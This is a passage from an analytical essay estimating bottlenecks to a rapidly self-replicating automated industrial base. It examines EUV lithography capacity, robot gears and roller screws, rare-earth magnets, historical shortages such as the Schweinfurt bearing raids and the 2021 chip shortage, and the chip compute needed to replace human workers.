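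Buildings take even longer. On 8 September ASML (2026) began work on a second industrial campus in Eindhoven, which could eventually hold 20,000 workplaces. The first phase should be ready in 2029 and will hold at least 3,000 people, mostly from ASML's existing sites. ASML expects work in the new factory to be faster because modules will move through production in a steady flow, as in car and aircraft plants.

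Roos (2026) reported in March, in *ASML's BIC expansion gets the final green light*, that construction could not start until the city changed its zoning plan and the province granted an exceptional permit for nitrogen emissions. At the time, ASML hoped to have the first 5,000 employees on the campus by early 2028. The later announcement points to a smaller and later start, though it may not describe exactly the same phase.

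The campus will therefore contribute nothing to the increases planned for 2027 and 2028. ASML must intend to build most of the 85 and then 110 machines a year at its existing sites, which suggests that its floor space was not the tightest limit. Parts suppliers, above all Zeiss, are probably a tighter one. ASML's total purchases from Zeiss grew by 13% in 2025, less than half the rate at which ASML now wants to expand.

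Patel puts more weight on people. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics, and that nobody could quickly train more because the work is so specialised. His guess looks low for a business that sold ASML €4.4 billion of goods in a year, even though that total includes DUV lenses. ASML's hiring also suggests that the pool of talent isn't fixed. According to Jason's summary, 52% of its 44,000 employees have been there for less than five years, so the company has trained or absorbed more than 20,000 people in that time, though few of them polish mirrors.

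The number of lithography machines is nearly fixed over the next year or so, whatever anyone pays. The number in 2029 and 2030 depends mostly on how much ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers are willing to build now, and they have only just begun to believe that they should build more.

An industrial base that planned its own growth would have little reason for such caution, and it would not need many chips to build the machines. Even if the whole $1.2 billion price of three and a half machines were the cost of AI chips inside them, and chips made up only half the cost of a data centre, the machines would print enough to replace those chips in under three weeks. Under the payback bound, that would allow growth far faster than anyone proposes. Neither Patel's calculation nor ASML's sales figures show how long an optics workshop needs to reproduce its own polishing machines and interferometers,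 which is the harder question.

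## Are precision bearings, gears and screws a bottleneck too?

If demand for robots rose sharply, the first mechanical parts to run short would probably be reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong motion at a robot joint. Factories now make enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Bearings are far more plentiful. Most of these mechanical parts need to be accurate to micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), while chips need nanometre accuracy. The makers of these parts could probably expand much faster than ASML.

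### What the parts do

A rolling bearing lets a shaft turn with little friction. Balls or rollers run between an inner and an outer ring, and a cage keeps them evenly spaced. A ball that is larger than its neighbours carries more of the load and wears out sooner, so the balls in a bearing must match closely. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Rolling Bearings* (2025), a draft based on the international standard, sorts steel balls into grades. The diameter of a single ball may vary by 5 micrometres in the coarsest grade and by 0.08 micrometres (80 nanometres) in the finest. The finest grade's tolerance is still about 400 times looser than that for an EUV mirror.

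A strain wave gear has a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on the outside. The cup sits in a rigid ring with slightly more teeth on the inside. The motor spins an oval plug within the cup, pressing the cup's teeth into the ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth, so the cup turns once for every 100 turns of the motor. The gear is compact and has almost no play, so it suits robot wrists and fingers.

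In a cycloidal reducer, a crank makes a disc with rounded lobes wobble inside a ring of pins. The ring has one more pin than the disc has lobes, so each turn of the crank shifts the disc by one lobe. A disc with 39 lobes turns once for every 39 turns of the crank. Industrial robots use a version called an RV reducer, which adds planetary gears (small gears that circle a central one) in front of the disc. Humanoid designers also use planetary gears on their own in load-bearing joints such as the thighs.

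A good robot reducer keeps the error in its output angle to about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. An error that size moves the hand at the end of a 70 cm arm by 0.2 mm. At the rim of a gear with a 30 mm radius, it is only 9 micrometres, so tooth errors of a few micrometres use up much of the allowance.

In *Sensitivity Analysis of RV Reducer Rotation Error Based on Deep Gaussian Processes*, Jin, Shang and colleagues (2023) used factory measurements to study 15 sources of rotation error in one model of RV reducer. The disc and pins caused most of the error, while the planetary gears and output carrier had little effect. A maker could therefore relax the tolerances on the gears and carrier and save its best machines for the disc and pins.

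A planetary roller screw turns rotation into a straight push, for example to bend a robot's knee. Threaded rollers circle the screw inside a nut and touch the threads at many more points than the balls in an ordinary ball screw. According to *Review on thread profile modification methods for the planetary roller screw mechanism* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a roller screw carries six times the load of a ball screw of the same volume. But the first few threads tend to take most of that load and wear out early. In one analysis in the review, adjusting the thickness of the roller threads by 10 micrometres moved much of the load to the middle of the roller. An uncontrolled error of the same size could easily upset this distribution.

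### How many robots current output could supply

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI study, estimates how many robots the world's parts makers could supply today by dividing the current world output of each component by the number one robot needs. For example, the world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and the study's typical humanoid uses six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids. The limit for cycloidal reducers is the same, with 2 million made and four in each robot.

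The table compares these limits with Bloomberg's estimate of 81,700 humanoid shipments in 2026, cited in ITES China's *Humanoid Robot Parts Machining*.

| Component | Humanoids a year that current output could supply | Multiple of expected 2026 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 6 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 6 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 | 12 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 15 |
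| High-resolution encoders (which measure joint angles) | 1,250,000 | 15 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 18 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | 31 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 56 |

The gap between humanoid production and the reducer limit has shrunk quickly. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoids, so the limit was about 30 times that year's output. If production doubled every nine months from its 2026 level, it would reach the limit in about two years.

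Bearings are nowhere near a limit, because factories make tens of billions of them a year. Even if every humanoid needed a hundred, a million humanoids would use at most 1% of that output.

The reducer limit is generous because it assumes that every reducer goes to humanoids. Other customers already buy them, including the makers of the 570,000 robot arms produced in 2025. Better hands would lower the limit further. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and if other makers copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

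But many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and better software has often made up for simple grippers. An automated factory would also use many machines with fewer joints than a humanoid. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots and assume people run the expansion, so their figures describe the start of a self-replicating industrial base better than its later growth.

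### How fast reducer output could grow

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans. If robots suddenly became useful enough to replace much manual labour, they think output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Output would then double every 11 to 17 months from the date of the study, compared with every 2.6 years at ASML's planned pace.

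They give several reasons for optimism. Reducers need micrometre-level accuracy but no cleanroom. Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily and accepting low margins, as they did in solar panels and batteries. Their suppliers and customers are often close by, so they can test and change designs faster than the established Japanese makers.

These reasons make rapid growth believable, but the 10- to 30-fold range is still a judgement. Quality control could slow growth. Even leading companies cannot fully control the consistency of their RV reducers, according to *Development of abnormal diagnosis and factory evaluation standards for RV reducer*, and the industry has no common test standard. Workers still listen for some faults because noise meters miss them. *Subpixel Edge Localization via Ruled-Sigmoid Surfaces* notes that the most accurate instruments measure a cycloidal disc point by point,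 which is too slow for checking parts on the production line.

Automation could help with both problems, and manufacturers can still make simpler improvements. A cutting method called skiving shapes the tooth housing of an RV reducer two to three times as fast as the usual method, but its tools still wear too quickly, according to *Research on cutting mechanism and process optimization method of gear skiving*.

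### From steel wire to finished part

Most bearings start as a steel with about 1% carbon and 1.5% chromium. Steelmakers have to keep oxygen below ten parts per million, because it forms hard specks where cracks begin. Bhadeshia's *Study guide* describes how manufacturers soften the steel to shape it. Then they heat it to about 840°C, cool it quickly in oil or salt, and warm it again to about 160°C, which leaves it very hard but less brittle.

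To make balls, a press cuts wire into pieces and squeezes each into a rough sphere with a force of about ten tonnes. Other machines remove the ridge the press leaves. The balls are hardened, ground and then lapped, which means that plates rub them with a fine abrasive such as diamond powder. Dilba (2023) says in *Impeccably round and smooth*, an article for the German bearing maker Schaeffler, that inspectors measure the roundness of a sample but check the surface of every ball.

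Gears and screws are similarly cut, hardened and then ground. Hardening slightly distorts a part and makes it hard to cut with ordinary tools, so its final accuracy usually depends on the grinding machine. Grinding machines matter more for expansion than presses and furnaces do.

Several companies make machines for producing roller screws. The German company Junker Group sells machines that grind the internal threads of the nuts. EMAG, also German, offers a full line for the screw shafts, from turning to thread grinding, which it describes in *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws*. Swiss and Japanese firms are also strong in precision grinding.

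The long nuts in humanoid robots' roller screws are especially hard to grind. Tesla's Optimus and XPENG's IRON use an inverted design in which the thread runs the full length of the nut, so the grinding wheel has to reach deep inside on a slender arm that can bend. *Progress and key technologies in thread machining* compares grinding with turning, whirling (cutting with a fast-spinning ring of blades) and rolling. Any of these alternatives might relieve a shortage of grinders if it became accurate enough.

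The best parts come from few companies. Nabtesco, a Japanese firm, claims more than 60% of the market for industrial-robot gears. Sun and colleagues put Schaeffler's share of planetary roller screws at nearly 70% after it bought the manufacturer Ewellix in 2022. They find that Chinese roller screws are less accurate and less consistent than the leading foreign ones. But several Chinese firms have recently entered the market, and their customers are close by, since Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026.

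American robot makers are in a weaker position. Building a common type of robot arm in the United States costs about 2.2 times as much as in China, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, and even components labeled American rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials.

### Magnets

Robot motors depend on China even more than gears do. The strongest motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, often with some dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when hot. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that in 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of the sintered magnets (pressed from powder and baked), up from about half in 2005.

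In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven heavy rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some foreign carmakers cut output or briefly closed plants. China eventually granted licences, but magnets from other countries still sold at a premium.

In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which also covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, then suspended them in November. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The suspended measures also cover some industrial diamonds, which matter for grinding hard steel. The April 2025 rules on dysprosium and terbium have stayed in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). In June 2026 China also put ten American companies on its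 export control list, including the owner of the only rare-earth mine in the United States, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

Replacing this supply would take years. The IEA expects today's magnet plants outside China, even with their planned expansions, to meet well under 20% of demand outside China in 2035. New projects could narrow the gap, but the IEA finds that those announced so far would not close it. Equipment is part of the reason. Only one company outside China makes the machines for one process that improves the best magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

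How much magnets matter to a self-replicating industrial base depends on where the base is. A base inside China would start with nearly the whole magnet industry, while one in the United States or Europe might have to build its own magnet plants before it could make robots in large numbers. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because rare earths are a tiny part of a finished product's cost. The IEA estimates that tripling their price would make a car only 0.1% more expensive.

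Engineers can also use less rare earth material. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan cut its demand by 30%. Motors without rare earths exist, but they are usually heavier for the same power. The extra weight matters a great deal in a robot's arm but very little in a machine tool bolted to the floor.

### How a tool can make something more accurate than itself

Engineers learned long ago how to make machines, such as grinders, that are at least as accurate as the machines that made their parts. A base that makes its own precision machines therefore need not lose accuracy with each generation.

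The classic method makes a flat surface with no flat surface to copy. A worker rubs two metal plates together, with a thin layer of coloured paste to show where they touch, and scrapes away the high spots until they fit. The two plates may still be curved, because a shallow bowl fits perfectly against a shallow dome. A third plate exposes the error. If a, b and c are the heights of the three plates above a perfect plane at matching points, then plates that fit in every pairing must satisfy

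a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0

The only solution is a = b = c = 0, so all three plates are flat. However, three plates with the same twist can also fit one another, so the worker has to give one plate in each pair a quarter turn and compare again. The British engineer Joseph Whitworth popularized the technique in the 1830s. The scraper can be crude, because the accuracy comes from comparing the plates.

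Ball makers rely on a similar effect. When many balls roll between two plates, the largest carry the most load and lose the most metal, so the balls become closer in size as the machine runs. The German mechanic Friedrich Fischer reached a precision of 20 micrometres this way with a ball mill in 1883.

Measurement can also improve without a better reference. For example, the angles around a full circle add up to exactly 360 degrees, so a technician can find the errors in a divided circle by comparing its parts with one another. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys many methods of this kind. In a modern version of the three-plate test, an interferometer compares pairs of optical surfaces and a computer works out the error in each. *Pixel Based Absolute Topography Test for Three Flats* (Parks, Shao and Evans, 1998) demonstrates this on surfaces 150 mm wide and flat to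 within 25 nanometres.

Reducer factories also use comparison, measuring their parts and pairing those whose errors offset each other. This makes the assemblies more accurate than the factories' equipment could achieve alone, according to *Study on an Assembly Prediction Method of RV Reducer*, which describes the practice.

An industrial base could therefore start with ordinary machine tools and work its way up to precise ones. This would take time and require stable temperatures, since a steel part one metre long grows by about 12 micrometres when it warms by 1°C. Scraping and adjustment depend on skilled people today, though robots with good touch sensors might learn to do them.

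Producing the precision parts for new machines would take little of the existing machines' time. Suppose a grinder finishes one part every ten minutes, and a new grinder, including its share of the machines that make its other components, needs a thousand such parts. The old grinder could make them in a week. Even if it took several times as long, this would not limit a base that doubles every year. Assembly, adjustment and testing probably take longer. Binder's payback time of 29 days for machine tools can't be applied directly to precision grinders, because it averages them with much simpler machines.

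### Why these parts are easier to expand than lithography

Robot gears and roller screws each have a dominant supplier, but unlike ASML and Zeiss in EUV lithography, these suppliers have rivals that already make usable parts. A shortage would therefore give customers a reason to help the second-best producer improve.

The factories are also smaller. A parts maker can open with a few grinders and add more as orders grow, while a leading-edge fab needs almost all of its 2,000 tools before it can finish a wafer. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory takes six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. The building for a reducer plant would probably take no longer, but the plant would also have to wait for its grinding machines.

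Designers can also replace some precision drives with other gears. The humanoid arm in *RAIPAL* (2026) uses compact planetary gears with a ratio of 22 to 1 in its upper joints instead of high-ratio precision drives. Its builders chose how tightly the gears mesh by testing the balance between play and friction, which avoided repeated changes to the tolerances. This substitution would not help if the gears had to come from makers of precision planetary reducers, whose output is just as limited, but ordinary gear factories might be able to make simpler designs.

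Software can correct some of the remaining error. A gear's inaccuracy largely repeats with each turn, so a controller with a record of it can move the motor slightly to compensate. Engineers have worked on such corrections for decades, and *Transmission Error Compensation for Industrial Robots Using Fourier Series* (2026) is a recent example. Compensation works less well for play between the teeth, because the joint can move freely through the gap whenever the load changes direction.

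Reducers could still hold back robot production for the first few years. The companies that make reducers and grinding machines would have to expand before knowing whether the boom would last, as ASML and Zeiss did. If they waited for firm orders, reducer output might keep doubling every two years or so, even though the technology would allow much faster growth.

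## What happened when vital parts ran short in the past?

When a vital part ran short in the past, the factories that needed it often stopped within days. Engineers usually found a workaround within months, unless the shortage was of an input that nobody could replace or make elsewhere. The cases differ in how much stock users held, how quickly others could make the part, and whether a cruder design would do.

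### The Schweinfurt raids

In 1943 Allied planners thought ball and roller bearings were the weakest point of the German war economy. Aircraft, tanks and trucks all needed them, and a few plants in Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's output. British analysts knew where the factories were, had good estimates of how much each one made, and expected that destroying them would cripple weapons production.

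American bombers attacked the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), the official American study of the bombing's effects, Schweinfurt's output in September was 35% of its level before the raid. The worst damage was to the department that made the balls at Kugelfischer, one of the main plants. Its output fell from 140 tons in July to 50 in September, according to the official air force history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. A second raid on 14 October damaged Kugelfischer again and badly hit the ball department of its main rival. That department also supplied the rival's other Schweinfurt factory and its plant in Stuttgart.

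The Survey's investigators went through the industry's records, questioned its managers, and found no evidence of "any measurable effect on essential war production".

Much of the explanation is that German industry had far more bearings than anyone realised. After the October raid the armaments minister, Albert Speer, put Philip Kessler in charge of bearings and gave him priority over other users of labour and materials. Kessler's staff ordered a census of stocks and set severe penalties for false returns. By 9 November firms had reported eight million bearings, and the staff moved 4.5 million of them to factories that were short. Arms makers held six to twelve months' supply of nearly every type. The British had counted the bearing makers' stocks but badly underestimated what the users held.

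Some factories may still have run short. *Execution and Evaluation*, a chapter that defends the American bombing plan, describes factories sending motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to bring back single cases of bearings. It concludes that supplies were nearly exhausted, which the census contradicts. Some factories were probably desperate for a particular type of bearing while others had plenty of it.

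The machines also survived better than the buildings. Allied analysts thought the October raid had destroyed more than half of Germany's bearing capacity, but it damaged only about 10% of the machines. The British had expected replacement machines to take nine months to build, but German toolmakers built them in four.

Engineers also found that many products did not need ball bearings. In a plain bearing, the shaft slides on a film of oil inside a smooth sleeve. This usually creates more friction than a ball bearing, but a plain bearing is much easier to make. Designers used plain bearings wherever they could, which considerably reduced demand for ball bearings.

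Some types were still scarce, and Germany turned to Sweden for those. The Swedish company SKF, which owned part of the Schweinfurt works, normally exported about a tenth of the bearings Germany used. Britain had persuaded Sweden to limit the total value of these exports. But the agreement did not restrict which bearings SKF could sell, so the company sent the types Germany needed most. The Allies closed this loophole only in June 1944.

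Meanwhile the army helped the industry find new sites for its Schweinfurt machines, and about a third of the equipment had been moved by the next heavy raids, in February 1944. Those raids also hit the bearing plants in Berlin, Stuttgart and Steyr in Austria, and by April total German bearing output had fallen by half. Even so, figures in *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945*, a study of the economics of the bombing, show that aircraft production rose from 2,015 in February to 4,219 in July. The total weight of the planes also doubled, so the increase did not come simply from building smaller ones. Bearing output was back to its pre-raid level by the autumn, about a year after the first attack.

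Germany had a lot of slack. According to the same study, most German factories worked a single shift, and bombing damaged or destroyed only 6.5% of the country's machine tools. A self-replicating base that ran around the clock and reinvested everything would have fewer idle machines and probably smaller stocks. It could still redesign its products, but substitutes can be worse. Bearings made without Swedish steel failed much more often in Britain and Germany, and Naked Capitalism's *The Economics of Neutrality in World War II* (2019) reports that this grounded many British aircraft when the air force badly needed them.

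### Would steadier attacks have worked?

The Americans lost 60 of the 291 bombers they sent on the October raid, and they did not return to Schweinfurt for four months. Defenders of the plan argue that this pause saved Germany. After the war Speer agreed, saying, according to *Execution and Evaluation*, that continuous attacks would have critically weakened arms production after two months and stopped it completely after four. According to the air force history, the Survey took the milder view that the shortage might have become critical if the Allies had followed up the 1943 raids.

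Speer's fear dated from October 1943, before the census revealed the stocks. If users held six to twelve months' supply and half the output was lost, the stocks could have covered the gap for one to two years, although some types would have run out much sooner. Half the output was lost in the spring of 1944, yet aircraft production kept rising. Steadier raids would surely have caused more trouble, but a complete stop within four months seems unlikely.

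Repeated attacks did cut Germany's fuel supply. All of its aviation petrol came from a small number of synthetic plants, and heavy raids on them began in May 1944. Output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, although as many as 350,000 people worked to repair, disperse and rebuild the plants. The largest, at Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid, but bombers hit it 22 times in all, and it averaged 9% of its capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. Germany used up its fuel stocks in about six months. Early in 1945 it massed 1,200 tanks at the Vistula to stop the Russians, but the tanks ran out of petrol and the Russians overran them.

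Persistence was only part of the difference. An aircraft engine cannot run without petrol, but a machine can often use plain bearings instead of ball bearings. Germany also could not easily split up its synthetic plants, which were huge and interconnected, while bearing makers could move their machines one by one into other buildings.

In this respect a leading-edge fab is more like Leuna than like Schweinfurt. Its 2,000 or so tools have to work together in one extremely clean building, so they can't be spread among small workshops. However, a growing industrial base would run short of chips because existing fabs could not keep up with demand, not because someone had bombed them.

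### Expanding an industry in wartime

Expansion under pressure is therefore a closer parallel than recovery from damage. For example, Japan's conquests in South-East Asia in early 1942 cut off about nine-tenths of America's natural rubber. The country had about a million tons in stock and normally used around 600,000 tons a year, so it had less than two years to find a replacement. In 1941 it had made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber.

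During the Second World War, the US government paid for a new synthetic rubber industry. It also rationed petrol, mainly to save tyres, and imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour. By 1944 the new plants were making more than 700,000 tons a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that the industry took four years to build, even with massive government funding.

A German company had developed this kind of rubber before the war. The difficulty was making enough of it, especially butadiene, its main ingredient. The long-term plan was to make most of the butadiene from petroleum, but refineries were also trying to produce aviation fuel. In 1943 most butadiene came instead from alcohol, much of which distillers made from grain.

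Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after several such shocks. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means output doubles each year. The doubling times are calculated from their figures.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 3.1 years | 8 months |
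| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | almost no growth | 5 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | almost no growth | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière label the drone figures as world production of FPV drones, small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. That seems inconsistent with their statement that this production went from artisan workshops to more than two million a year, so the row may describe drones of all kinds. From the cases most like robots, they conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They think mature kinds of robot could then double every 10 to 16 months.

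The table shows that output of complicated products can double in well under a year and that growth like this can last for several years. But war industries grew partly by converting factories from other uses. American carmakers stopped making cars and built tanks and aircraft instead, while the economy as a whole grew by less than 20% even in its best year. A self-replicating base could not grow that way for long, because it would eventually run out of capacity to convert. Conversion could work very well for a small sector, though. Lithography uses a tiny part of the world's engineering capacity, so an economy determined to expand it would have plenty to divert.

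The closest wartime parallel to chip-making equipment is probably machine tools, which the table leaves out. Every new arms factory needed them, and toolmakers could not simply convert car plants, which were customers for the same machines. American output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling roughly every 13 months. Toolmakers added shifts and farmed out parts to other firms. Output then fell steeply because the new factories had their equipment. Machine tools were mostly established designs from many competing companies, so the case is a better guide to grinding machines for robot gears than to EUV machines.

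### A brake valve and a car chip

On 1 February 1997 a fire destroyed the production lines of Aisin Seiki, a Japanese supplier that made nearly all of Toyota's brake proportioning valves. The valve, a small metal part that balances the pressure between the front and rear brakes, cost only a few dollars. Toyota kept at most a few days' stock, and by 5 February almost all its Japanese assembly lines had stopped.

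*The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1998) describes the recovery. Aisin sent out drawings, and more than 60 companies, including Brother, best known for sewing machines, began making the valve, many for the first time. They had none of Aisin's specialised machines, so they used general-purpose machine tools and worked out their own methods. The first good valves arrived less than four days after the fire, and Toyota had most of its lines running again by 7 February. The improvised methods were slow and expensive, but that hardly mattered because each missing valve held up a whole car.

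A shortage of cheap chips did far more damage in 2021. When car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, carmakers cancelled their chip orders, and chipmakers sold the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. Car sales soon recovered, but by then the fabs were full. On 19 March 2021 a fire broke out at a fab in Naka, Japan, owned by Renesas, one of the world's largest makers of car chips. It burned about 600 square metres, a small part of the cleanroom, but Renesas took four weeks to restart production and about three months to return to full capacity. Shipments took another few weeks to recover because wafers spend so long in the fab.

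Many of the missing chips were microcontrollers, simple processors that run things like brakes and window motors. They usually cost a few dollars or less and were mostly made with older manufacturing processes. In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cut carmakers' production by 7.7 million vehicles that year, close to a tenth of normal world output, and their revenue by $210 billion.

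Carmakers tried to work around the chip shortage. General Motors left out features such as heated seats, and Peugeot replaced digital speedometers with analog ones in some cars. Tesla's engineers redesigned controllers and rewrote their software to accept other chips. These measures saved some production, but the shortage lasted well into 2022, and some chips were scarce for longer.

Unlike the parts that ran short after the Aisin fire, microcontrollers cannot be made in a machine shop. Another fab first needs suitable tools and a process that matches the design, and then the wafers take months to make. The carmaker also has to test the new chip before using it in the brakes. The shortage was worse because chipmakers had little reason to build new fabs for old, cheap chips. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical buyer of the scarcest kinds of chip had 40 days' supply in 2019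 and less than five in 2021.

A shortage of chips made without EUV can stop an assembly line. In 2021, scaling up production at older nodes took more than a year, even though the technology was well understood and customers were losing billions. One reader of Binder's work thought these chips would be easy to scale up, and technically that may be right.

### How easily firms replace a particular input

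Famous shortages are a biased sample because people rarely write about shortages that cause no trouble. Economists have therefore used natural disasters as experiments. An earthquake or flood hits some suppliers and spares others for reasons unrelated to their customers, so economists can tell from a customer's losses how badly it needed the missing input.

In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016), Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat linked listed US companies to their suppliers and studied some 30 years of major disasters. When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points. The drop was mainly among customers of specialised suppliers, such as those that did a lot of research or held many patents. Customers had little trouble replacing standard goods. The customers' other suppliers, which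 the disaster had not hit, also lost sales, because a company that is missing one part buys less of the others.

The 2011 earthquake in Japan cut the supply of parts to American factories owned by Japanese companies, which rely heavily on them. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2019), by Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar, uses monthly customs and production data to show that the factories' output fell by about the same percentage as their imports from Japan in the months after the earthquake. From this, they estimated that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, was about 0.2 between Japanese and other materials. It was close to zero between materials as a whole and the factories' own labour and equipment.

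Vasco Carvalho and three colleagues followed the same earthquake through supply chains inside Japan in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, published in 2021. Firms that bought from companies in the disaster area grew 3.6 percentage points less over the following year than similar firms that did not. The losses also spread to customers' customers. The disaster lowered Japan's growth by about half a percentage point that year. But they estimated an elasticity of substitution between different purchased inputs of about 1.2, several times higher than the estimate from the American factories.

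Substitution seems to get easier over longer periods. Alessandra Peter and Cian Ruane studied what Indian factories bought several years after the country's 1990s tariff cuts, which changed the prices of some materials much more than others. They found that factories readily substituted one material for another, with elasticities well above one.

These studies cover different countries and inputs, so their estimates do not form a single curve. Still, the growth formula gives very different results across the range of estimates. Suppose an input accounts for 5% of costs and half of it disappears.

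| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output when half the input is lost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 1.2 | 3% |

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.2 for the coming decades. The disaster studies suggest that this is about right for the first few months of a shortage but too low for the long run. The comparison is loose because Jones and Tonetti's figure is for whole tasks, while the disaster studies cover purchased parts and materials. The long-run estimates also come from firms, such as factories in India, that could switch to a different fibre or metal already on sale and did not have to find a new way of making chips.

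### What this means for a growing base

In the first weeks or months of a shortage, output falls almost in proportion to the supply of the missing part, and stockpiles are the main protection. Within about a year, designers can usually find ways to use less of the part, and other suppliers start to make it. Building a large new industry takes two to four years, even when money is not a constraint.

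These delays would matter more to a base that doubles every year than to today's economy. If growth stopped for six months, the base would end up about 30% smaller than it would have been. Fast growth would probably also cause such shortages more often, since suppliers would keep running into limits that nobody had noticed. A planner with accurate data on every warehouse could avoid the confusion that Kessler's census cleared up, but might also run down the spare stocks that made the census useful.

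These cases don't show the limit of redesign, because Germany only needed to get through the war and Toyota only needed to return to its earlier output. If an industrial base doubles every year, halving the number of chips in every machine delays a chip shortage by only one year.

All the successful workarounds also used something that people already understood. Plain bearings are older than ball bearings, the synthetic rubber had worked in Germany, and Aisin had the drawings for its valve. These cases are therefore poor evidence about inputs with no known substitute, because engineers would have to invent one, and a few months of urgent work may not be enough. For the finest chip patterns, the known alternative to EUV is printing in several passes with DUV machines, which is slower and cannot make patterns as fine. How much that would matter depends on how many chips with such fine patterns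 automated industry would need.

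## How many advanced chips would automated industry need?

Automated industry would need advanced chips mainly to run the AI that replaces human workers. If Binder's estimate of the computing power needed per worker is right, the AI chips that Patel thinks the world could make in 2030 could do the work of about 2 billion full-time workers, more than half the world's current workforce. If each AI worker needed a hundred times as much computing power, the same chips could do the work of only about 22 million. Machines need many other chips too, but most of those come from mature nodes.

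### The chips inside machines

Each joint of a robot needs a microcontroller that adjusts the motor thousands of times a second, power transistors that switch the motor's current, and sensors for position and force. The microcontroller does little arithmetic, so a slow, cheap one is enough. The power transistors must withstand tens or hundreds of volts, which would destroy the tiny transistors of a leading-edge chip. Chipmakers therefore use mature nodes for nearly all of these parts.

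These parts also take up little silicon. Suppose a humanoid robot has 30 joints and each joint needs 200 mm² of chips. A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,000 mm², so after scrap it could supply about ten robots. A million robots would need 100,000 wafers, which is as many as the largest fabs start in a month.

However, mature fabs are busy. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). AI data centres add to the demand. SMIC's orders for AI-related controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips, which combine control circuits with power switches, grew faster than the company expected (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*).

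Industry could take chip capacity from other users. Industrial and automotive customers brought in 17% of SMIC's revenue in the second quarter and consumer electronics 44%, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). If wafers are divided in the same proportions, taking over the whole consumer share would increase industry's supply 3.6-fold, or almost two doublings, without a new fab. However, the 2021 car-chip shortage shows that switching a line to other products can take many months. Chinese firms are also adding capacity. Hua Hong Grace, for example, is expanding a plant in Wuxi and has a new 40 nm low-power process in stable production, according to Li's *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process* (2026).

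### How much computing power replaces a worker

Engineers measure the speed of AI chips in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs each second. One PFLOP/s is 10^15 operations a second. Nobody knows how much computing speed an AI needs to do any human job, so researchers usually start from estimates of the brain's computing speed.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of answering the question. One calculates the arithmetic needed to imitate the signalling between neurons, and another scales up from a part of the brain that AI can already imitate, such as the retina. He found figures from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough.

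Binder combined that middle figure with a current AI server, which has eight chips, performs about 30 PFLOP/s and costs about $275,000. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the AI that replaces one needs only part of a brain's worth of computing on average:

2,000 ÷ 8,760 × 1 PFLOP/s ≈ 0.23 PFLOP/s

30 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 130 workers per server

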